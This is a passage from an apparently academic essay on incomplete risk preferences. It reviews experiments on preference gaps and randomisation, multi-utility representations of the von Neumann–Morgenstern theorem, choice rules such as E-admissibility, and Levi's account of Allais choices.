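People with wider ranges also moved their switching points more when a lottery was repeated. Each extra £1 of width went with about 11p more movement, after allowing for differences between lotteries. Cubitt and colleagues point out that this fits two explanations. People may report a wide range because they know their judgements vary, or they may lack decisive reasons for choosing either option. The answers are also compatible with a settled preference that people do not fully know, because someone in that position should also say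 "I'm not sure about my preference".

If gaps were the main cause of Allais choices, people with wider ranges should violate independence more often. The researchers tested this in eight comparisons between neighbouring pairs of lotteries and found a clear link in only one. So the ranges, whatever they measure, don't explain most of the violations in these valuations.

Butler and Loomes had earlier used a similar method in *Imprecision as an account of the preference reversal phenomenon*, with four answers that included "I think I prefer" one option "but I'm not sure". They were studying preference reversals, in which a person chooses one lottery over another but puts a higher value on the one they rejected. In a common case, the person chooses a likely small prize but puts a higher price on an unlikely large one. People's ranges of money values were wider for the unlikely large prize, which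 left more room for its stated price to be high. Their model also predicted an opposite kind of reversal, which appeared in the data. Small, unbiased errors around a settled ranking do not readily explain both kinds of reversal.

### Letting people decline to choose

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) tried to give people a reason to report gaps in their preferences honestly. They asked 639 people online to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble, for example, paid $2 if it was a verb and $14 if it was not. People could prefer either gamble, rank them equally, or say that they did not know how they ranked them. Their answers trained an algorithm that would later choose between two other gambles for them. The algorithm ignored every "I don't know" answer, so inventing a preference risked training it incorrectly.

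Thirty-nine per cent of people answered "I don't know" at least once, but these answers made up only about 3 per cent of comparisons. Uncertainty about the word of the day explained little of this. Among people who were sure of their estimated odds, 36 per cent gave at least one such answer, compared with 43 per cent of those who were unsure. When Nielsen and Rigotti told new participants the exact odds, the figure was 37 per cent. Most of these answers therefore seem to come from people's attitudes to risk.

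People did not confuse gaps in their preferences with indifference. When they compared a gamble with itself, 93 per cent ranked the two the same and fewer than 1 per cent said they did not know. They also tended to report gaps between gambles with very different payoffs, and indifference between gambles with similar payoffs.

The same people also answered the questions without the options of indifference or "I don't know". They reversed 14 per cent of the strict preferences they had stated when those options were available. Reversals were most common on the questions where other people had said they did not know, with correlations of about 0.8 across questions. If every reversal is evidence of a gap, 98 per cent of people had at least one gap. But Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that random choice could also produce the reversals, and an error model also predicts more doubt and more mistakes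 on the hardest questions.

The 3 per cent figure may be too low, because people can only report a gap they notice, and they may choose by a rule of thumb before noticing one. But some of the reports may not reflect gaps in anyone's attitude to risk. In a version with unknown prizes and needlessly complicated arithmetic, 76 per cent of 200 new participants said "I don't know" at least once. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, also object that the payment scheme did not guarantee that answering honestly was in participants' interest, and that someone who wanted a random mixture of two gambles had no way to convey this to the algorithm.

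Other experimenters have charged people for putting off a choice. In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) let people pay a small amount to postpone choosing between lotteries, and concluded that people's preferences were "significantly incomplete". In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) ran a similar experiment with headsets, and 35 per cent of people paid to defer. For most of them, transitive but incomplete preferences fitted the data better than standard utility maximisation did.

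Paying to postpone a choice is hard to explain as a mistake by someone who already knows which option they want. But a person with complete preferences may sensibly pay to wait if they expect to learn more about the options or value keeping them open. Halevy and colleagues therefore do not treat deferral as clear evidence of incomplete preferences.

### Leaving the choice to chance

If inconsistent answers are mistakes, people should be able to avoid many of them when they know that a question is about to be repeated. Agranov and Ortoleva (2017), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked people the same questions several times, first spread out among other questions and then three times in a row, after telling them about the consecutive repetitions. A large majority varied their answers in both parts. For some questions, people could also pay a small fee to have a simulated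 coin decide, and a minority did.

*Flipping a Coin* (Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker, 2018) found that 53 per cent of people used a coin flip to make a decision when doing so was free. In a questionnaire afterwards, few said they did so to avoid regret. Most gave answers suggesting they did not know which option they preferred.

Agranov and Ortoleva, in *Ranges of Randomization*, then measured how widely people randomise. Students at the University of California, Irvine, compared a fixed option with one that improved from row to row. In each row they chose a number from 0 to 10, which set the chance of receiving each option. A choice of 3, for instance, gave a 30 per cent chance of the option on the left and a 70 per cent chance of the option on the right. These choices determined what people were paid. Among the 148 students in the analysis, most mixed the options in more than one row:

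| Choice between | Students who mixed over a range | Average range of x |
|---|---|---|
| An even chance of $20 or nothing, and a sure x | 72% | $5.30 to $11.90 |
| A sure $18, and an even chance of x or nothing | 74% | $28.40 to $44.70 |
| An even chance of $22 or nothing, and an even chance of x or $4 | 64% | $15.10 to $19.40 |

An expected-utility maximiser can be indifferent in at most one row. If the sure sum has utility U and the toss has expected utility V, mixing them with probability m gives mU + (1 − m)V, which cannot exceed the larger of the two. Someone who values the toss at $8 and mixes it evenly with a sure $11 therefore gives up roughly $1.50. In the first choice, students who mixed did so in 9.3 of the 19 rows on average.

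Errors of judgement are unlikely to explain this. People's numbers usually fell in an orderly way from row to row, whereas independent errors would have made them jump about. Errors should also be rare far from the point of indifference, but these students mixed over sums that differed by more than a factor of two.

The toss for $20 pays $10 on average, so a risk-averse person should take any sure sum above $10 over the toss or any mixture of the two. Yet of the students who mixed over a range, 73 per cent were still mixing when the sure sum was above $10. In ordinary lists, which did not allow mixing, choices were typically risk-averse. One would expect this pattern if people were undecided between cautious and adventurous attitudes and leaned towards caution when they had to choose.

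Another explanation is that people may have complete preferences but still like a mixture of two lotteries better than either one. Such preferences, which economists call convex, violate independence but contain no gaps. Agranov and Ortoleva accept that their results fit either convex preferences or gaps. In *Stable Randomization*, Agranov, Healy and Nielsen found high rates of randomising in several kinds of choice, and most of it persisted after people received explicit training. That makes confusion less likely, but it does not distinguish convex preferences from gaps.

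Willingness to pay can help distinguish a strict preference for a mixture from a gap in preferences. Someone who strictly prefers a mixture to either option should be willing to pay at least a little for it, whereas someone with a gap may accept the mixture without thinking it better. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019) used this idea in experiments on bets with unknown odds. About half of the participants behaved as a model with gaps predicts, and Cettolin and Riedl could not attribute the pattern to mistakes or probability weighting.

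Halevy and colleagues designed a stricter test, also of beliefs. They asked 218 people to bet on whether the left or the right shape was larger. People could mix the two bets. For each bet, they also reported what chance of winning the same prize would be just as good, and they could give a range. If the experimenters drew a lottery whose chance of winning fell inside the range, the person received either the bet or the lottery, with equal probability.

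Suppose someone reports a range of 45 to 55 per cent for both bets. Offered a lottery with a 54 per cent chance of the prize, this person would rather have an even mixture of the lottery and the bet on the left than the lottery alone. The same is true of the bet on the right. If their preferences are complete and convex, they should then find an even mixture of those two mixtures at least as good as the lottery. But exactly one of the two bets must win, so the combined mixture gives a 52 per cent chance of the prize whichever shape is larger. No one who wants the prize should accept that in place of a 54 per cent chance.

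People mixed the bets in 63 per cent of rounds. Their answers fitted indifference in 32 per cent of those rounds, complete preferences that favour mixing in 38 per cent, and neither in 30 per cent. Among the 114 people who passed all three checks with easy shapes, answers fitted neither in 26 per cent of mixed rounds. The researchers regard the share that fitted neither as a lower bound on gaps in preferences, since people with gaps can happen to choose in ways that complete preferences allow.

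One comparison from the same experiment is especially hard to explain as noise. People picked the larger of two squares 58 per cent of the time and the larger of two rectangles 55 per cent of the time, which was not a statistically significant difference. Yet they reported a range for at least one bet in 32 per cent of rounds with the squares and 54 per cent with the rectangles. For the squares, half the people gave each bet exactly 50 per cent, which suggests indifference. If ranges only reflected how often people misjudge, they should have been about equally common for squares and rectangles, since the error rates were similar.

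Permana (2020) found little demand for randomising when people could say "I am not sure what to choose", which led to an even draw between the options. The high rates of randomising in other experiments may therefore depend partly on how researchers offer it.

### Is it the gamble that people find hard?

People may also be unsure because they find it hard to work out what a gamble is worth to them. Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber, in *Cognitive Uncertainty* (2023), asked people to value gambles and then to say how sure they were of their valuations. Those who were less sure responded less to changes in probability, overvaluing small chances of a prize and undervaluing large ones. Making the problems more complex strengthened this effect.

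Enke and Graeber propose that people combine a rough calculation with a default answer near the middle of the range. Suppose someone would value a 10 per cent chance of $100 at $10, and a 90 per cent chance at $90, if they reasoned perfectly. If they give half the weight to a default of $50, they will report $30 and $70. They will seem to weight probabilities unevenly, even though their underlying attitude is to value a gamble at its average payoff.

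In this account, the person already has an attitude to risk but is unsure how to apply it. Agranov and Ortoleva point out that the person still reaches one valuation for each gamble, so the account gives no reason to mix options over a range. Halevy and colleagues add that answers to the confidence question do not affect pay and need not reveal anything about preferences.

The economist Ryan Oprea went further in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024) by removing the risk. He described each lottery as 100 boxes of money, one of which would be opened at random. In a riskless version, people received the average of all the boxes instead. If ten boxes hold $25 and the rest are empty, for example, the riskless version pays $2.50 for certain, and anyone who wants more money should value it at that. But people made much the same errors in both versions, and those who made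 larger errors in one tended to make larger errors in the other. Oprea concluded that much apparent probability weighting comes from mistakes in handling complex information.

Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu replied in a 2025 comment that many participants had misunderstood the riskless tasks. Three quarters had missed at least one comprehension question. Those who missed none valued the riskless versions at close to the amount these actually paid out, but still valued lotteries in the usual uneven way. This weakens Oprea's conclusion considerably. However, people who pass comprehension questions are probably also better at averaging the contents of boxes, so dropping everyone else may remove some real effects of complexity along with the misunderstanding.

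Complexity can explain some of the "I don't know" answers in Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, particularly in the version with added arithmetic. It explains less well why students mixed a sure sum with an even chance of $20 or nothing, because there is very little to work out. They may have found it hard to decide how much they disliked the risk of getting nothing, even if they fully understood the gamble.

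### Does one person have one attitude to risk?

If people have a settled attitude to risk, different ways of measuring it should give similar results. Frey and colleagues tested this in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (2017). They gave 1,507 adults 39 measures, including choices with real money, questionnaires about risk-taking, and questions about activities such as smoking. People's stated attitudes were only weakly related to their choices in the money tasks. But the questionnaires did reveal a general tendency to take risks, which was stable over six months in 109 people who took the measures again.

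Larger collections of data show a similar pattern. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity of risk preference measures* (Bagaïni and colleagues, 2025) combined 358 measures from about 579,000 respondents. Self-reports were more stable over time than behaviour in experimental tasks, and different measures agreed poorly with one another.

Error alone can make measures of the same attitude disagree. The highest expected correlation between two noisy measures is the square root of the product of their reliabilities, where reliability is a measure's correlation with a repeat of itself. If two measures each have a reliability of 0.5, their expected correlation is at most 0.5, even if they measure the same thing.

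But error does not seem to explain all of the disagreement. Agranov and Ortoleva also gave their students two investment tasks. Results on these tasks correlated at 0.80 with each other, but only at 0.11 to 0.25 with three risk measures from ordinary choice lists. Even if the lists had a reliability of just 0.5, correlations of up to about 0.63 would have been possible. The investment tasks group all risk-seeking people together, which may explain part of the shortfall, but the gap is large.

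Poor agreement between measures is still weak evidence of unsettled attitudes. A person might have one definite attitude to investments and another to lotteries, or might have no settled attitude to either and answer each question as its format suggests. Butler and Loomes's preference reversals fit the second possibility. The stability of self-reports also shows that an attitude can be settled enough to make one person reliably more cautious than another without fixing an exact price for every gamble.

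### How much of the imprecision is a real gap?

A pure noise model, in which people have a settled attitude and make only random errors, can produce reversed choices, varying valuations and some of the disagreement between measures. It does not easily explain why people mix options in an orderly way over a wide range of sums, since mixing would leave them worse off if they really preferred one option. It also does not predict that people will report ranges far more often for rectangles than for squares when they judge both about equally well.

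The mixing experiments also come close to a direct test for gaps. If a student mixes the toss with a sure $8, and still mixes when the sum rises to $9, a small improvement has not settled the choice. The ranges over which students mixed were also similar in size to the stated ranges. The average for the $20 toss was about $4.75, or 24 per cent of the difference between the prizes, counting students who did not mix as having a range of zero. Cubitt and colleagues found ranges of about a quarter of the difference for lotteries with similar odds, although their participants had no financial reason to report them.

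Only part of that quarter should be counted as indeterminacy in the strict sense. Some people who mix probably have complete preferences that favour mixing, and some who say they are unsure probably have a preference they cannot yet identify. In the experiment with shapes, complete preferences could not explain about three in ten of the rounds in which people mixed, but those gaps concerned beliefs, and nobody knows whether the share is similar for attitudes to risk. In Nielsen and Rigotti's evidence, which does concern attitudes to risk, people reported gaps in only a few per cent of comparisons. Strict gaps therefore probably account for a minority of the measured imprecision, mostly in choices where neither option is clearly better.

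A few gaps among many clear preferences may matter little for predicting what someone will do, but a single gap is enough to violate the completeness axiom.

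## What does the representation theorem prove when preferences have gaps?

Most of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem still holds without completeness if the agent satisfies the other axioms, with a slight change to continuity. Every preference the agent has is still consistent with maximizing expected utility, but representing all of them takes a set of utility functions instead of one. When functions in the set rank two options differently, the theorem doesn't determine which one the agent chooses.

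### Aumann's one-way theorem

Robert Aumann proved the first result of this kind in 1962, in a paper that McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, describe as the first systematic treatment of the subject. He kept transitivity and independence but weakened continuity. Suppose that mixing any chance of A into B, however small, produces a lottery that the agent prefers to C. Aumann required only that the agent should not then prefer C to B. For lotteries over finitely many outcomes, he proved that an agent who meets these conditions has at least one utility function u such that

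- if A ≻ B, then EU(A) > EU(B)
- if A ∼ B, then EU(A) = EU(B)

The theorem runs in one direction only. A preference for A implies that A has the higher expected utility, but a higher expected utility does not imply a preference, because the pair may be a gap. Take the agent that is undecided between the utility functions x and √x. The function x + √x has both of Aumann's properties for this agent. It gives the coin toss for $100 or nothing a value of 55 and a sure $40 a value of about 46.3, yet the agent has no preference between them. (The function x alone narrowly fails. The agent prefers a sure $50 to the toss, but x gives both a value of 50.)

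Aumann's function describes a completion, which fills the gaps and keeps all the agent's existing preferences. So an observer who asked only about pairs on which the agent has a preference could never rule out that it was maximising expected utility. Its answers would match those of an agent that maximises x + √x, and also those of one that maximises x + 10√x. The three agents differ only in how they choose when the first has no preference.

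### From one function to a set

In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a theorem that runs in both directions, which Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, restates and extends. An agent's preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and a continuity condition if and only if there is a set U of utility functions such that

A ≽ B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B) for every u in U

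This is the multi-utility representation, of which the undecided agent's pair of functions is the simplest case. (The theorem also assumes that the agent finds every lottery at least as good as itself, which completeness would otherwise guarantee.)

Suppose the lotteries A₁, A₂, … converge to A and the lotteries B₁, B₂, … converge to B. If the agent finds each Aₙ at least as good as Bₙ, the continuity condition requires it to find A at least as good as B. For example, if the agent finds $51, $50.10, $50.01 and so on, approaching $50, each at least as good as the coin toss for $100, it must also find $50 at least as good.

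This continuity axiom differs from the one in von Neumann and Morgenstern's list, which requires that if A ≻ B ≻ C, some mixture of A with a small chance of C is still better than B. The undecided agent prefers a sure $50 to the toss, and the toss to nothing. But if the $50 comes with any chance of getting nothing, the mixture's average value falls below $50, so the function x ranks the toss higher. The agent then either has no preference or prefers the toss, which violates the original axiom. Dubra proved in 2011 that an agent has no gaps if it satisfies independence and both kinds of continuity and has at least one strict preference. So one cannot simply delete completeness from the list and leave the other axioms unchanged.

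The proof of the 2004 theorem is easiest to follow with three outcomes: nothing, $30 and $100. We can write each lottery as a list of their probabilities, in that order. A sure $30 is (0, 1, 0), and the coin toss between nothing and $100 is (½, 0, ½). Subtracting the toss from the sure $30 gives (−½, 1, −½).

Independence implies that an agent's preference between two lotteries depends only on their difference. Suppose A − B = C − D and A ≽ B. By independence, an even mixture of A and D is at least as good as an even mixture of B and D. But the mixture of A and D is the same lottery as an even mixture of B and C, because the differences are equal. So the mixture of B and C is at least as good as the mixture of B and D. By independence again, we can remove B from both sides, so C ≽ D.

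The next step is to collect all the differences A − B for which A ≽ B. Mixing both lotteries with a third shrinks their difference without changing the preference, so the collection contains every positive multiple of its members that is also a difference between two lotteries. By transitivity and independence, the collection also contains the average of any two of its members. If A ≽ B and C ≽ D, then an even mixture of A and C is at least as good as an even mixture of B and C, which is at least as good as an even mixture of B and D. These differences and their positive multiples form a convex cone, a shape that spreads out from zero and has no dents. Continuity ensures that the cone includes its boundary.

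Any such cone is the intersection of a set of half-spaces. Each half-space is defined by a weight for each outcome and contains every difference whose weighted sum is at least zero. The weights are utilities, because the weighted sum of A − B is EU(A) − EU(B). Each half-space therefore gives one utility function, and A − B lies in the cone exactly when EU(A) is at least EU(B) under every one of these functions.

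The utility function x gives the difference between the sure $30 and the toss a value of 30 − 50 = −20, while √x gives it about 5.48 − 5 = 0.48. The signs differ, so neither this difference nor its reverse is in the cone, and the agent's preferences have a gap between the two options. If the agent had complete preferences, then for every difference, either it or its reverse would be in the cone. The cone would then be a single half-space (unless the agent was indifferent between all lotteries), and one utility function would be enough to represent the preferences.

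The agent's preferences determine the cone but not a unique set of utility functions. The set represents the same preferences if we change the zero point or unit of any function in it, or add a positively weighted sum of its functions. For example, if A has at least as much expected utility as B under both x and √x, it also does under x + 10√x. Two sets represent the same preferences exactly when they generate the same closed cone, after allowing for changes of zero point and unit. An agent undecided between two definite attitudes to risk can therefore have the same preferences as an agent undecided across the whole range between them.

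Dubra and his colleagues proved the theorem only for outcomes that form a compact metric space, which includes any finite set and any range of money between a fixed minimum and maximum. They left open whether it holds for lotteries with finitely many possible prizes drawn from an arbitrary set. Leonetti answers that it holds if the set is finite or countably infinite, but can fail for any larger set.

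McCarthy and colleagues study the question for mixture spaces, which are sets whose members can combine in any proportion, as lotteries do. Independence is not plausible for all such spaces; few people's preferences satisfy it for mixtures of coffee, milk and sugar, for example. Where independence holds, continuity guarantees a multi-utility representation if the space has countably many dimensions, but not always if it has more. McCarthy and colleagues prove that adding a condition called countable domination restores the guarantee. Roughly, it requires a countable list of comparisons such that no difference in value is infinitely larger than every difference on the list. The problem with larger spaces does not arise for an agent that chooses among finitely many sums of money.

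### What survives, and what the gaps take away

An agent with a multi-utility representation still behaves like an expected-utility maximiser in many ways. Its preferences satisfy independence, so its firm preferences never show the Allais pattern. It prefers any lottery that offers better chances of larger prizes, as long as every utility function in the set rises with money. An observer who knows the set can predict the agent's choice between two options whenever all the functions favour the same one.

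But when the undecided agent compares the $100 toss with a sure sum between $25 and $50, we can't use the theorem to predict its choice. Suppose the agent takes the toss over a sure $40 on one occasion, and a sure $30 over the toss on another. Neither choice goes against any of its preferences, but no single utility function that ranks $40 above $30 can explain both, since the toss would have to be worth at least $40 and at most $30.

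The argument for convergence uses the theorem to infer that an agent that satisfies the axioms behaves as if it maximises expected utility. When preferences have gaps, the theorem supports only the weaker conclusion that the agent behaves as if it respects every ranking on which a set of utility functions agrees. How much weaker this is depends on how widely the functions in the set differ. If the set contained only u(x) = x, where x is money, and a slightly curved function, the agent would be nearly as predictable as an expected-utility maximiser. If the set contained every function that increases with money, the agent would prefer one lottery to another only when the first offered at least as good a chance of reaching any given sum, and a better chance of reaching some sum.

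### How can a set of utilities guide choice?

An agent whose preferences have gaps needs a rule for choosing within them, as well as a set of functions. Maximality permits any option unless another available option is preferred to it. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, E-admissibility, which permits only options that are best according to at least one function in the set. Apart from ties, the two rules agree when there are only two options, but they can differ when there are three.

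Suppose the undecided agent can have a sure $40, a coin toss for $100 or nothing, or a coin toss for $81 or $9:

| Option | Value by x | Value by √x | Value by x + 10√x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure $40 | 40 | 6.32 | 103.2 |
| Toss for $100 or nothing | 50 | 5 | 100 |
| Toss for $81 or $9 | 45 | 6 | 105 |

Both functions rank the toss for $81 or $9 second. The agent does not prefer the sure $40 to it, because x ranks the $40 lower, and does not prefer the toss for $100 to it, because √x ranks that toss lower. Maximality therefore permits all three options. E-admissibility permits only options that are best by at least one function, so it permits the sure $40 and the toss for $100 but not the toss for $81 or $9.

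This changes if the set also includes blends of the two functions. By x + 10√x, the toss for $81 or $9 is the best of the three. The same is true of x + k√x for any k between 5 and about 15.4. Adding these blends does not change a single preference, but it changes what E-admissibility permits. The rule therefore depends on a fact about the agent that its preferences do not reveal, namely whether it takes compromises between its two attitudes seriously or only the attitudes themselves. (Levi's own version of the rule includes the blends.)

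Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, prove a similar point about beliefs. Two agents with different sets of probabilities can have the same preferences between every pair of options. But if both follow a rule like Levi's, there is some larger menu from which they would accept different options. Likewise, an experimenter would have to offer an agent more than two options at a time to find out in what way its attitude to risk is indeterminate.

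Even with all the blends, the rules can disagree. Suppose the last option is instead a coin toss for $81 or $4, which has a value of 42.5 by x and 5.5 by √x. Maximality still permits it, because neither of the other options is better by both functions. But it is not best by any blend, because a mixture of the other two options, with a three-quarters chance of the sure $40 and a one-quarter chance of the toss for $100, has the same value by x and a higher value, about 5.99, by √x. The agent prefers this mixture to the toss for $81 or $4. If it can roll dice to choose between its options, the mixture is available and maximality no longer permits that toss. Seidenfeld and colleagues point out that whether maximality permits an option can thus depend on whether the agent can randomise.

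The case for E-admissibility is that every choice it permits is completely justified, in that someone with one of the agent's own utility functions would make it. The objection is that it can permit an option against each of two rivals alone but forbid it when both are available. Suppose the agent's set of utility functions contains only x and √x. The agent may then choose the toss for $81 or $9 over the sure $40, and may choose it over the toss for $100, but may not choose it when all three are available. Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, finds this hard to accept, because neither rival gives the agent a reason to reject the option.

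How much of the convergence claim holds depends on the choice rule. Under E-admissibility, each choice maximises expected utility for some function in the set, although different choices may need different functions. Under maximality, even a single choice from a menu of three may not maximise expected utility for any function in the set. Neither rule produces a single utility function that predicts what the agent will do in every gap. A cautious rule that ranks options by their lowest valuation in the set would settle nearly every choice, but it would violate independence.

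### Unsettled tastes and unsettled beliefs

An agent can also have gaps because it is unsure how likely events are, even if its utilities are settled. In one of Seidenfeld and colleagues' examples, an agent thinks an event has a probability somewhere between 25 and 75 per cent. It can take a bet worth 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, the opposite bet, or an option worth 0.4 either way. Maximality permits all three, but E-admissibility rules out the safe option, because at least one of the bets is worth 0.5 or more at any probability. The mathematics is much the same as for unsettled utilities, with a set of probabilities replacing the set of utility functions. For agents unsettled in both ways, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane in 1995 and Robert Nau in 2006 used sets of pairs of a probability distribution and a utility function. Nau showed that separating beliefs from tastes takes a stronger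 axiom, because otherwise the value of a prize may depend on which event occurs. Evidence about the event can close a gap in beliefs, but an agent that knows a coin is fair learns nothing from further tosses about how much risk to accept. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's theorem concerns lotteries with known probabilities, so any gaps in the preferences it covers come from tastes.

### Can a coin toss be better than what it leads to?

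A multi-utility agent may prefer neither of two options to a third, but still prefer a coin toss between the two to the third. In the example with bets, the agent prefers neither bet to the safe option worth 0.4. But a coin toss between the bets is worth 0.5 whatever happens, so the agent prefers it to the safe option.

Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, argues that such preferences conflict with a very plausible principle called Negative Dominance. Under this principle, an agent should strictly prefer one lottery to another only if it strictly prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Agents with complete preferences rarely have trouble satisfying it. If such an agent prefers no outcome of the first lottery to any outcome of the second, then the worst outcome of the second is at least as good as the best outcome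 of the first, so the agent should not prefer the first lottery.

Lederman's example is Mira, who collects matchsticks and marbles. She values each linearly over small numbers and is neutral about risk, so a coin toss to win or lose four matchsticks is exactly as good to her as keeping what she has. She has no settled exchange rate between the two goods. In particular, she has no preference between keeping her collection and trading two of either good for four of the other. Should she accept a coin toss between those two trades?

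By independence, she should. Write each change to her collection as (matchsticks, marbles). The argument goes as follows.

1. A coin toss between (4, 0) and (−4, 0) is exactly as good to Mira as no change, and so is one between (0, 4) and (0, −4). By independence, an equal chance of all four results is also exactly as good as no change.
2. Improve two of the results. When she would lose four matchsticks, give her four marbles, and when she would lose four marbles, give her four matchsticks. The possible results are now (4, 0), (−4, 4), (0, 4) and (4, −4), and she prefers this lottery to no change.
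3. Group the results in pairs. An even chance of (−4, 4) and (0, 4) is exactly as good as (−2, 4), because only the number of matchsticks varies. An even chance of (4, 0) and (4, −4) is exactly as good as (4, −2).
4. By independence, the improved lottery is exactly as good as an even chance of (−2, 4) and (4, −2), which is the coin toss between the two trades. So Mira prefers that coin toss to no change.

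But she prefers neither trade to no change, so her preference violates Negative Dominance. Lederman proves that the conflict persists under weaker assumptions, including ones that allow Mira to be averse to risk within each good. The conflict arises only if two options each form a gap with the status quo while something in between them is better than the status quo. A multi-utility agent can also avoid the conflict if its set of utility functions is wide enough. Lederman shows that an agent satisfies Negative Dominance if its set contains every function that rises with both goods, although such an agent has very few firm preferences between gambles.

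When the outcomes are sums of money, the conflict does not arise for an agent whose only gaps concern risk. Such an agent can rank all sums because it always prefers more money to less. If every prize in one lottery is at least as large as every prize in another, then every utility function in the set gives the first lottery at least as high an expected utility, so the agent cannot prefer the second.

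The conflict returns if lotteries themselves count as outcomes. Compare the coin toss for $100 or nothing with a sure $49 and with a ticket that has a 12 per cent chance of winning $900:

| Option | Value by x | Value by √x |
|---|---|---|
| Toss for $100 or nothing | 50 | 5 |
| Sure $49 | 49 | 7 |
| 12% chance of $900 | 108 | 3.6 |
| Even chance of the $49 and the ticket | 78.5 | 5.3 |

The agent has no preference between the $100 toss and either the $49 or the ticket. But it prefers an even chance of the $49 or the ticket to the $100 toss, because both functions give that mixture a higher value. If the ticket counts as an outcome, these preferences violate Negative Dominance. If only money counts, they do not, because the mixture is then a 50 per cent chance of $49, a 44 per cent chance of nothing and a 6 per cent chance of $900, which the agent prefers to anything the toss can pay.

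It is not obvious where the description of an outcome should stop. A job or a house is a prize, but it also leads to further gambles, and an agent with an unsettled attitude to risk may be unable to rank two jobs for that reason alone. But when an agent knows the chances of the final prizes, there is a good case for counting only those prizes. We can see what can go wrong if other prizes count too by considering Competitiveness, a stricter relative of Negative Dominance that Bales, Cohen and Handfield defend in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*. Competitiveness permits an option if its result is no worse than that of any alternative in every state of the world.

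In a version of a puzzle by the philosopher Caspar Hare, the undecided agent chooses between two gambles on a separate coin. On heads, the first gamble pays $40 and the second gives a ticket for a toss worth $101 or nothing. On tails, the first gives a ticket for the $100 toss and the second pays $41. If tickets count as results, the agent has a gap on both heads and tails, so Competitiveness permits the first gamble. But the second gives the same chances of slightly larger sums, and every function that rises with money ranks it higher. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that in cases like this an agent must prefer the gamble with the better chances, which seems plainly right for money. Negative Dominance is weaker than Competitiveness and avoids this mistake, because the agent prefers $41 to $40, even though the two sums come up on different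 sides of the coin.

### Which principle should give way?

The conflict between gaps and Negative Dominance can arise without independence. In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) derive it from a principle about what is good for people. Suppose that the life of an artist and the life of a banker are not comparable in value, even if the artist's life improves slightly. In one lottery, a coin decides which of two people becomes an artist and which becomes a banker. A second lottery gives both people the slightly better artist's life on heads and the banker's life on tails. Each person has the same chance of either life in both lotteries, but the artist's life is better in the second, so the second lottery seems better for everyone. Yet a world with one artist and one banker is not comparable with a world with two artists or two bankers, so by Negative Dominance the second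 lottery is not better.

They present this as an argument against incomparability, but suggest that people who want to keep it should replace Negative Dominance with a weaker principle. Under this principle, one lottery is better than another only if, on every acceptable way of filling the gaps, some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. These outcomes can differ from one way of filling the gaps to another.

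This reply suits the agent with an unsettled attitude to risk. The ticket for $900 is better than the $100 toss under the function x, and the sure $49 is better under √x. Under any blend of the two functions, the average value of these two prizes is higher than the value of the $100 toss, so at least one of them must be better than it. The agent therefore knows that, however it settled its attitude, the coin toss would offer a chance of something it preferred to the $100 toss, though it cannot yet say which prize that would be. The reply is less convincing for people who think some values are incomparable as a matter of fact, since on their view there may be nothing left to settle.

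Another reply is to keep Negative Dominance and drop independence, which Lederman shows is consistent. In his theory, an agent always prefers better chances of better prizes, and values a lottery at its average whenever the agent can compare all its possible prizes. Mira may then decline the coin toss between her two trades. But Lederman admits that he has no good explanation of why independence should fail here. The usual defence of Allais choices, that people care about the worst result, does not help, because the problem arises even for someone neutral about risk. The theory also leaves no gaps in preferences between money lotteries, since all their prizes are comparable, so it would have to change to describe an agent with an unsettled attitude to risk.

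One could also conclude that rational preferences have no gaps. Lederman considers the puzzle some evidence for this, but not strong evidence, because outcomes may be easier to rank than gambles over them. He compares bundles of dollar bills, which anyone can rank by counting, with the gambles in a casino, which may have no single correct ranking. Trouble ranking the gambles is no reason to doubt the ranking of the bundles. The undecided agent likewise ranks every sum of money but not every gamble for money.

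## Do unsettled attitudes explain Allais choices?

Preference gaps alone do not produce the Allais pattern, since an agent with a gap in one of Allais's choices also has a gap in the other. But the agent still has to choose, and two theories explain the pattern by how it chooses. The philosopher Isaac Levi suggested that people choose the more secure option when expected utility does not settle the choice. In the cautious expected utility theory of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, people assign each gamble the lowest value that any of their possible attitudes gives it.

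### Levi's appeal to security

Levi (1986), in *The Paradoxes of Allais and Ellsberg*, starts from the view, shared with the pragmatists Charles Peirce and John Dewey, that people should suspend judgement on whatever is in dispute while they are still looking into it. Levi applied this to values as well as facts, so someone who has not settled how much a prize is worth should not choose as though they had. Expected utility may then fail to rank the options, and Levi's rule of E-admissibility permits any option that has the highest expected utility under at least one utility function the person has not ruled out.

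Suppose that in the common-consequence problem, winning nothing has a utility of 0 and winning $5 million has a utility of 1, but a person has not settled whether the utility of winning $1 million is 0.85 or 0.95.

| Option | Expected utility if $1m is 0.85 | Expected utility if $1m is 0.95 | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: $1m for sure | 0.8500 | 0.9500 | $1m |
| First choice: 10% chance of $5m, 89% of $1m, 1% of nothing | 0.8565 | 0.9455 | nothing |
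| Second choice: 11% chance of $1m | 0.0935 | 0.1045 | nothing |
| Second choice: 10% chance of $5m | 0.1000 | 0.1000 | nothing |

At 0.85 the riskier option is better in both choices, and at 0.95 the safer one is. All the options are therefore E-admissible, and the person can turn to other considerations, such as security. The simplest measure of security is the worst possible result, which favours the sure million in the first choice. In the second, both options can leave the person with nothing, so either is permissible. A person who then takes the 10 per cent chance of $5 million shows the Allais pattern. The reverse pattern cannot occur, because this person never gives up the sure million.

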